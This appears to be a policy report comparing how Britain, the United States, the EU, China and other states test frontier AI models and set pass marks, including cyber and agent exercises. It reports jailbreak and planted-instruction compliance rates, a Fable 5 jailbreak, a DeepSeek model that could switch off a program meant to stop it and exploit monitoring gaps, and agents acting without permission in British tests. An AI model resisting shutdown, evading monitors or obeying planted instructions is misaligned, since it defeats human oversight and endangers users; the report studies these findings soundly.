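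July's lower pass rates don't necessarily mean that agents are much less safe than chatbots, whose best rates in the February exercise were about 99%. The models and tasks were different, and an agent could fail in July without doing harm. It failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it couldn't use its tools well enough to finish one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was dangerous or just bad at using its tools.

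Human scorers and AI judges often disagreed about whether an agent had passed. Two more models, C and D, read the record of everything an agent did and marked it pass or fail. Human scorers then marked the same records. Model C disagreed with the human scorers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts. The human scorers recognised the request as malicious, but the AI judges thought it was harmless. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed it for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

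The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both AI judges were stricter. So one institute can't correct another's automated scores by the same amount in every language. The human scores were also imperfect, since people sometimes disagreed about whether a record showed any harm.

### How a setting changed the result

The cyber group has the clearest example of a setting that changed a result. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. At first, all three teams used the same settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and tools for running commands and code.

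The testers then changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At higher temperatures, the model chooses unlikely tokens more often. The testers had started at 0.7 and tried four other values between 0.55 and 1.15. Model E solved significantly fewer tasks at high temperatures, while Model F's results hardly changed.

Seah and colleagues think two other settings explain the difference. At each step, the testers had limited Model F to the 64 most likely tokens, and further to the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Model F couldn't produce a very unlikely token at any temperature. Model E had no such limits. The explanation is plausible, but the group didn't test it by changing those limits.

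An institute needs to know more than the temperature to repeat another institute's test. Temperature also doesn't have the same effect in every test. When Korea's testers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in the fraud tasks, Model A's pass rate did not change significantly.

Most other changes made little difference to the cyber results. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. Doubling the token limit barely helped, even though Model E had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed.

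The choice of puzzles mattered most. Model F solved over half of the Intercode tasks with 125,000 tokens, while the models solved only about 5% of Cybench with 150,000. Two institutes that used the same settings but different puzzles could therefore give very different accounts of how well a model hacks.

The result also depends on how testers count successes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. An institute that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would credit the model with all 45, while one that averages the attempts would report a lower score.

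### Who ran the models

In joint testing, institutes have seldom repeated the same test independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classifies the documented role of each of the ten members in the three exercises, and finds that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the fraud group, Singapore ran the main tests using its own software and sent the results to the other members, who scored them. France and Korea ran some variations with other models. Agreement among members on the main results was therefore agreement on how to score Singapore's runs.

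The cyber group came closer to real repetition because three teams ran the same models. But the classification lists the EU AI Office as an example of "execution without design", meaning it ran tests others had designed. The United States contributed indirectly, because the group used the American centre's version of Cybench.

Kenya, the network's only African member, had mainly scored answers in the earlier exercises. In July it wrote ten fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cyber results. There is no record of it running a model, though *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* acknowledges that this doesn't prove it was unable to. But a government without its own computers and access to models would have to trust the lead institute's runs, even if its staff co-wrote the report.

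### What the network agrees on

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* contrasts the new emphasis on measurement with a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks".

Since then the network has published guidance but no new joint exercise. The new name probably didn't cause the gap, because the last exercise came five months before the renaming.

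UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points members agreed on at the San Diego meeting. Most are ordinary rules of good research. Testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the records for mistakes and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

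The open questions matter more to a government that wants to use a foreign result. Members hadn't settled whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They also hadn't settled how much to disclose about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole product as well as the model inside it.

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES for short, followed this with its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. Some of the advice addresses problems from the July 2025 exercise. For instance, it recommends that testers check AI judges against human scorers on a sample of answers, and record the temperature and other settings. Testers should also adjust their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, since otherwise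 the prompts may suit only the questions used to adjust them.

Two institutes could follow the same guidance and publish different scores for the same model. NAAIMES wants testers to grade all models' answers by the same standard, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should keep the prompt fixed to learn how well models do under identical conditions, but they may need to find the best prompt for each model to learn the most it can do.

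It also leaves out much of the work that governments care about most:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps a person do something
- the interpretation of results

So the members have no common guidance yet on testing whether a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen, or on what a government should conclude if it does. This doesn't prove that they disagree. NAAIMES may cover these subjects later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will focus particularly on agents next.

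The guidance isn't binding, and institutes like the British one are not its main audience. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the guidance as help for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance draws heavily on a draft by the American centre, which hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement. The centre might well do both, but other members have reason to check whether the methods it proposes happen to favour American models.

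### GLM-5.2: two institutes, nearly the same answer

The best test of agreement is a model that two institutes assessed separately. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The American centre, then still called CAISI, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The British institute, UK AISI, covered the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

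| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Hacking | Hacking, general ability, security of agents, safeguards |
| Hacking tasks | 70 short tasks, simulated company networks | 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, 285 hacking puzzles |
| Closest earlier models at hacking | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on networks | Opus 4.6 |
| Gap at hacking | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on networks | About 4 months, going by release dates |
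| Gap in general ability | Not tested | About 6 months, going by release dates |

Both institutes concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. They used different tasks and different limits on how much text the model could produce, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that neither result was a fluke. But the results aren't fully independent, because the institutes work together and both use the British software Inspect.

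The British result for networks was less favourable to the Chinese model. In a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

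The American centre, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in more detail. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose. These tasks are closer to what a capable attacker would do. A government that saw only the results from the 30 requests would think the safeguards were fairly good.

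The British institute also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open-weight models. Both bodies point out that users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. They agree on the practical conclusion, although only the American centre measured refusals in any detail.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two, five or eight months behind

The estimates are further apart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model that both institutes tested in 2026.

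| Tester | Tasks | Result | Gap to the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own selection | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| British institute | Short hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| British institute | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| American centre | Nine tests in five subjects | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

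The third row doesn't fit the British institute's own headline that both Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind. V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

CAISI gets its estimate with item response theory, a method from school testing. The centre gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

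p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

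A model's overall score depends on the mix of subjects tested. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics but solved only 32% of the hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An institute that tested only mathematics would find almost no gap between them.

DeepSeek's estimate was much more flattering than CAISI's mainly because the two chose different tests. Errors in running the tests don't seem to explain the difference, since CAISI repeated one of the company's tests, on graduate-level science, and got the same result. DeepSeek had an interest in choosing tests on which its model did well. CAISI, which has a duty to assess adversaries' systems, had committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek.

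It could still have chosen tests that were especially hard for Chinese models. Both Chinese models were far behind on PortBench, one of its private software tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, they scored 75% and 81%. The most likely reason the gap is smaller on the public test is that companies can train their models on public questions or similar ones. That makes a private test the better measure, but other governments can't check PortBench for themselves.

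The cost results depend just as much on which model V4 Pro is compared with. UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, an expensive model, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model of similar general ability, and found V4 Pro between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they give very different impressions of how cheap V4 Pro is.

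### Political answers and shutdown

Some American tests of Chinese models have no British equivalent. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the ability, security and politics of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

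The political result depends heavily on language. In December 2025 CAISI published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI asked the model political questions and measured what share of the Party's talking points it went along with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI had added questions since September, so it warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

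The centre's published 2026 assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test. The centre may have continued these tests in private, or dropped them to publish faster. Its published testing changed even though its name and its duty to look for foreign influence stayed the same.

Chinese testers have examined some of the same models for other reasons. For example, CAICT checked DeepSeek's R1 for "sensitive" content, and R1 was also one of the three models in the American evaluation of September 2025.

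In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group published a test of what was then DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found better safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit weak spots in the monitoring. On long tasks it could also obey deceptive instructions. These findings don't contradict the British and American results for V4 Pro, because the two institutes' published work on that model covered hacking but not resistance to shutdown.

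Politics can also affect whether the public sees a result. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the American centre tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The official also writes that the British institute had published only on American systems until 2026, although its staff were testing open-weight models internally in 2025.

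### Testing together

The British and American bodies continued to cooperate after both had dropped "safety" from their names. In 2025 both looked for vulnerabilities in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. This work shows little about whether two institutes would get the same result, because they were trying to find as many weaknesses as possible for the companies to fix, and neither had much reason to repeat the other's work.

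The two have also written a joint paper on how to analyse the records of test runs, which NAAIMES recommends to other evaluators.

Their test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a better guide, because they published the numbers. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. The main results were:

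| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, the 41 browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that the model exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% figure in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the American models are unnamed. Two weeks earlier, the best score in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was 57%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Newer models probably explain most of the rise, but readers can't confirm that without the names.

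GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the American centre's earlier test and 24% in the joint assessment. Chance could explain much of this small difference, and it doesn't change the ranking. On "The Last Ones", the joint figure of 11 steps matches the point where the British institute had earlier seen the model get stuck.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't extend to well-protected companies. The assessment of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the assessments of other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

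### Method and purpose

Where the two institutes ran the same test, their figures differ by a few percentage points at most. They also agreed on which earlier model GLM-5.2 resembled, even though they chose different hacking tasks. Estimates for V4 Pro vary widely because the testers included different things, and most of those differences are in method. If Britain and the United States agreed on which subjects and rival models to include and how to count successes, they could probably bring their estimates much closer together.

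Purpose has more influence on what the institutes look for and how they describe it. The British institute compares open-weight models with closed ones because it wants to know how long defenders have before dangerous abilities become available without safeguards. It therefore stresses that the gap has shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The American centre compares Chinese models with American ones and emphasises that GLM-5.2 "lags behind the U.S. frontier", although both descriptions fit the same hacking results.

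Politicians can widen the difference. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 lists the scores and describes the model as well behind the best, but it contains no similar statements and doesn't estimate the gap in months.

Better methods won't settle the disagreement over political content. An American official who wants to avoid Party talking points and a Chinese regulator who wants to enforce them could both use a more accurate count of them, but they would still draw opposite conclusions from it.

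## What counts as passing in each state?

China has a numerical pass mark for AI services. In the EU, developers of the most capable models set their own limits, and the EU can step in if it finds those limits inadequate. Britain's institute gives no verdict. The United States government uses a secret threshold to select which models it examines, but has no public score that clears a model for release. The same model can therefore fail in China, pass in the EU and get no mark in Britain, and the official words "safety" and "security" explain very little of the difference.

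### China: nine acceptable answers in ten

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the final national standard for generative AI services. It has the same 31 risks and minimum of 2,000 test questions as the 2024 draft. Companies also need two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should answer and one of questions it should refuse. The refusal bank must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks.

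Testers draw questions from these banks at random. They also check samples of the data that the company used to train the model.

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
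| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Acceptable training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% |
| Acceptable training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The standard's main text sets the 90% limit, but the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. On refusals, the main text only requires the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or plainly invite illegal content, and to answer all others.

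The pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a chatbot could fail every question on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a chatbot that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank are about subversion, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and the standard allows 15 mistakes. Chinese companies probably won't try this, since the regulator is unlikely to accept a good average as an excuse.

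Chance can also affect whether a chatbot near the 90% limit passes. One that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 about one time in six. A company that tests its own product might be tempted to draw another sample if the first one fails.

A service that misses a limit is rated "non-compliant" for that part of the assessment. The technical standard carries no penalties of its own, but it supports the filing process that companies must complete before they launch. A company that fails would presumably have to retrain the model and test it again before the regulator allowed the launch. Once a service is running, the company must fix problems promptly and repeat the assessment after important updates. CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts when its AI companies compete so fiercely and update their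 models so quickly.

The filing law explains these limits better than the word *anquan* does. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the same word for its tests of severe risks, but even its worst rating wouldn't by itself stop a release. Under the filing law, a regulator has thousands of services to register, so it needs a pass-or-fail test that companies can run themselves. Politics determines much of what counts as a bad answer.

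### The EU: developers set the limit

The EU has no equivalent of China's 90% pass mark. A developer that signs the Code of Practice writes its own framework for judging its most capable models. The framework divides each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For hacking, a low tier might cover models that can write simple attack scripts, and a high tier might cover models that can take over a company network unaided. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached.

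The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It also has to report its reasoning to the AI Office.

Two developers can therefore set different limits and both comply. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to set its limit just above what its next model can do. But developers know their models best. They can also revise a framework much faster than the EU can revise a law, which matters because a fixed score on a hacking test from 2024 would be of little use now.

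The AI Office can challenge a developer's judgement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Rules based on what a model can do are unusual. In the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed, prohibitions apply to what people do with AI nearly four times as often as to what a system can do.

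Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of asking developers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test those models and reduce the risks. Developers that haven't signed the Code have to show that they meet the same obligations in another way. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies and covered copyright as well as safety, and that a misleading reply can itself lead to a fine.

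The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model yet. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it may not be able to check many frameworks closely. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Under draft rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A developer could release a model it considers acceptable and still be arguing about that decision long after withdrawing the model.

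The Code's chapter on these risks is called "Safety and Security", but who should set the limit is not clear from either word. It is clearer from the AI Act, which makes developers responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Office mainly checks how well they have done so.

### Britain: findings without a verdict

The British institute reports what it finds and leaves the decision about release to the developer. Its name can't explain this policy. In 2023, when the name still included "safety", the government ruled out declaring any system "safe", and it did not introduce a pass mark when it changed that word to "security".

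The law is part of the reason. The institute can't demand models or block their release, so a "fail" would have no legal force and might discourage the developer from sending its next model. A "pass" would also be awkward, because the company could advertise it and the government would share the blame if someone later used the model in an attack.

Tests also have scientific limits. A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a model that fails the test might succeed with a better prompt or more time. Even a clear improvement doesn't show where the pass mark should be. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break might deter a casual attacker but would not stop a hostile intelligence service.

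In July 2026 the British institute published an account of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Because the institute has no pass mark, it could describe what happened without deciding whether the models had failed.

Developers still use its findings to fix weaknesses before release, but this depends on their cooperation. Another government that reads a British report has to decide for itself whether the result is good enough.

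### The United States: a threshold for a closer look

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold for it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

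Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners". Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

The threshold only identifies models that the government wants to examine, so a model above it hasn't failed anything. The order doesn't set a result that a model must achieve during the 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the government hasn't finished by then, or if it disagrees with the developer about how to fix a problem. Formally, the developer can still release the model.

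The label itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank and points out that a developer can neither see nor contest the test behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision.

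Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and describes it as a way to test whether the most advanced American models can be used for hacking. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia went through a draft with officials on 4 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House hasn't disclosed who else has seen the framework or when companies will start using it.

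Most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

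| Part of the American system | What is known |
|---|---|
| Ability that the NSA's test measures | Hacking |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | NSA director |
| Longest review | 30 days |
| Test questions and tasks | Classified |
| Threshold score | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished, partly reported |
| Result needed for release | None known |

The order required the test to be kept secret but didn't forbid the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists the models it covers among the things that remained unclear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling". Hiding the test questions is easier to defend, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that doesn't justify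 hiding the criteria for choosing models.

The word "security" fits the American system better than it fits the other three, because it is in the order's title and the test measures only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. But its example of AI security is protecting an AI system from outside attack, while the NSA's test measures how well a model can attack others. The choice of hacking is explained more directly by Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities, which the Brennan Center says was part of the motivation for the order.

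The American testing centre's name is even less informative. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks, and only a consultative role to the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

### Two models taken offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed it could stop a release without a test. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export bureau restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models through a private "is-informed" letter, according to ChinaTalk. Officials can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule.

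The restriction applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that Anthropic turned the models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

The trigger seems to have been a jailbreak. The business site American Companies reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 produce dangerous material about software flaws. Anthropic then added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of test attempts. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts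 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

That 99% is the closest thing to a public American pass mark, but no official seems to have confirmed that it was the required score. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developers intend. Whether a model is aligned with American interests is a political judgement, and it is hard to see what test score would settle it.

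The existence of a jailbreak can't have been the only criterion. The British institute had found one in every system it tested, so a government that consistently applied that rule would have had to block them all. A jailbreak in a model with exceptional hacking skills is a more plausible reason. The Brennan Center mentions the possibility that Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department over military uses of its models also played a part. Allies of the administration deny this.

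On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration reportedly gave it the "green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events have made the framework voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now secretly favour some developers over others.

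"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, since OpenAI changed its launch because the government asked. But American developers can't tell in advance what would get a model approved, whereas an ordinary licensing system has conditions that applicants can read and try to meet. The government's power came from export law, not from the words "safety" or "security", and officials decided case by case how to use it.

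### One model in four systems

Imagine an American company with a closed model called Tern, which it wants to offer in all four places. Tern is good at hacking and biology, and it answers questions about Chinese politics more frankly than Chinese regulators would like. Its invented results are:

| Test | Tern's result |
|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a company network | 26 of 32 steps on average |
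| Difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses | 70% correct, against 40% for specialists |
| Main Chinese question bank | 870 acceptable answers out of 1,000 |
| Chinese questions that it should refuse | 276 refusals out of 300 |
| Chinese questions that it should answer | 9 refusals out of 300 |

In China, Tern fails two tests, one requiring 900 acceptable answers and the other 285 correct refusals. Most of its mistakes are frank answers about politics. It passes the test for wrongful refusals, where the limit is 15, but that doesn't make up for the two failures. The filing tests don't cover its hacking skills or knowledge of viruses.

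In the EU, the outcome depends on the developer's framework. Suppose the company has decided that a model that completes more than 24 steps is acceptable only with strong safeguards. Tern completes 26, so the company adds the safeguards, finds that they hold, does the same for biology and releases the model. A rival with a limit of 30 steps could release an identical model without the extra safeguards against hacking. The AI Office might question either decision, and would have good reason to ask the rival why 26 steps was acceptable.

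The British institute would tell the company, and perhaps the public, that Tern is close to the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps on a similar test in July 2026. It would also report how well Tern did on the virus questions and how long its safeguards lasted. The company could then release the model.

The NSA would probably designate Tern as a covered frontier model, though outsiders can't be sure without knowing the threshold. The company could offer the government up to 30 days' access and then release Tern. But if someone found a serious jailbreak during that time, the Commerce Department could send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The virus questions might matter too, since the framework reportedly mentions national security risks in general. The NSA's test, however, covers only hacking.

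| State | Hacking | Biology | Political answers | Wrongful refusals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not tested for filing | Not tested for filing | Fail | Pass | Blocked |
| EU | Acceptable under the developer's framework | Acceptable under the developer's framework | Not part of the decision | Not part of the decision | Accepted, unless the AI Office objects |
| Britain | Reported | Reported | Not tested | Not part of a verdict | No verdict, so the developer can release it |
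| United States | Probably above the threshold | Unclear | Not part of the NSA's test | Not part of the NSA's test | Flagged, and possibly blocked |

Now suppose the company retrains Tern for the Chinese market. The new version gives 940 acceptable answers, correctly refuses 291 questions and wrongly refuses 12. It passes all three Chinese tests, although it is as good at hacking as before. The retraining doesn't change the British findings on hacking and biology or the company's decision under the EU Code. The American testing centre might report that the new version repeats Chinese government narratives, but the NSA's hacking test would give the same result.

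If the company published Tern's weights instead, the American framework as Axios describes it would no longer cover the model, even though users could then remove its safeguards.

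## What does one state need before it accepts another's test result?

For decades, countries have accepted each other's tests of chemicals, radios and computer security products. They usually accept the measurements or the testers' conclusion, but decide for themselves whether to allow a product's sale. No government seems to have made such an arrangement for the most capable AI models yet. The difference between "safety" and "security" is a fairly small obstacle. A bigger one is that most governments haven't published the result they want a model to achieve. Developers also change their models faster than governments negotiate.

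### Data, findings and decisions

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new solvent in Canada. A Japanese laboratory has given the solvent to rats and recorded how many fell ill at each dose. Those records are data. Japanese experts conclude from them that workers can safely breathe the solvent below a certain concentration, which is a finding. The Japanese government then allows the solvent in household paint, which is a decision.

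Canada could accept the data and work out its own safe concentration without repeating the experiment. It would only have to trust that the laboratory used a suitable method and reported the results honestly. If it also accepted the finding, it would be relying on Japanese judgement about how much illness is too much. If it accepted the decision, the Japanese government would in effect choose which paints Canadians can use on their walls.

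Few countries go that far, but Australia and New Zealand do for most goods. Since 1998, a shop in either country has been able to sell goods from the other if they can legally be sold there. Weapons and medicines are among the exceptions, so even these close neighbours make their own decisions about some of the most dangerous products.

### Testing to the other side's rules

The EU and the United States chose a less ambitious approach in their 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*. An American laboratory can test products for sale in Europe, but it has to use the European rules, and a European laboratory has to use the American rules for products going the other way. The agreement covers six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, medical devices and inspections of drug factories. It expressly doesn't commit either side to accepting the other's standards.

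Much of the text is about how each government can trust the other's testers. Each government picks the testers in its own territory and audits them regularly. The other government has 60 days to confirm or oppose a new tester, and can keep it off the list with documented evidence that the tester is incompetent. Either government can also challenge a tester later, and can have it suspended if a joint committee can't settle the matter within ten days. Both governments normally still accept the results the tester produced before the suspension.

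Either government's regulators can still immediately ban or recall a product they consider dangerous, whatever the foreign test found, but they must explain why to the other government within 15 days. Each government must normally give 60 days' notice before it changes the relevant rules.

NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements* explains how test results are accepted across borders for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). An American testing body applies to NIST, which checks its qualifications and nominates it to the European Commission. If the Commission accepts, the body can assess products under European law while NIST continues to monitor it. NIST's checklists for these bodies include the EU's rules on common phone chargers and on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, so American testing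 bodies can already check products against European security rules.

Other sectors took much longer. American and European regulators did not fully recognise each other's inspections of human medicine factories until 2019, 21 years after the agreement. China is not part of that agreement, and neither the US nor the EU has to accept results that the other has agreed to accept from a third country.

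### Sharing a standard

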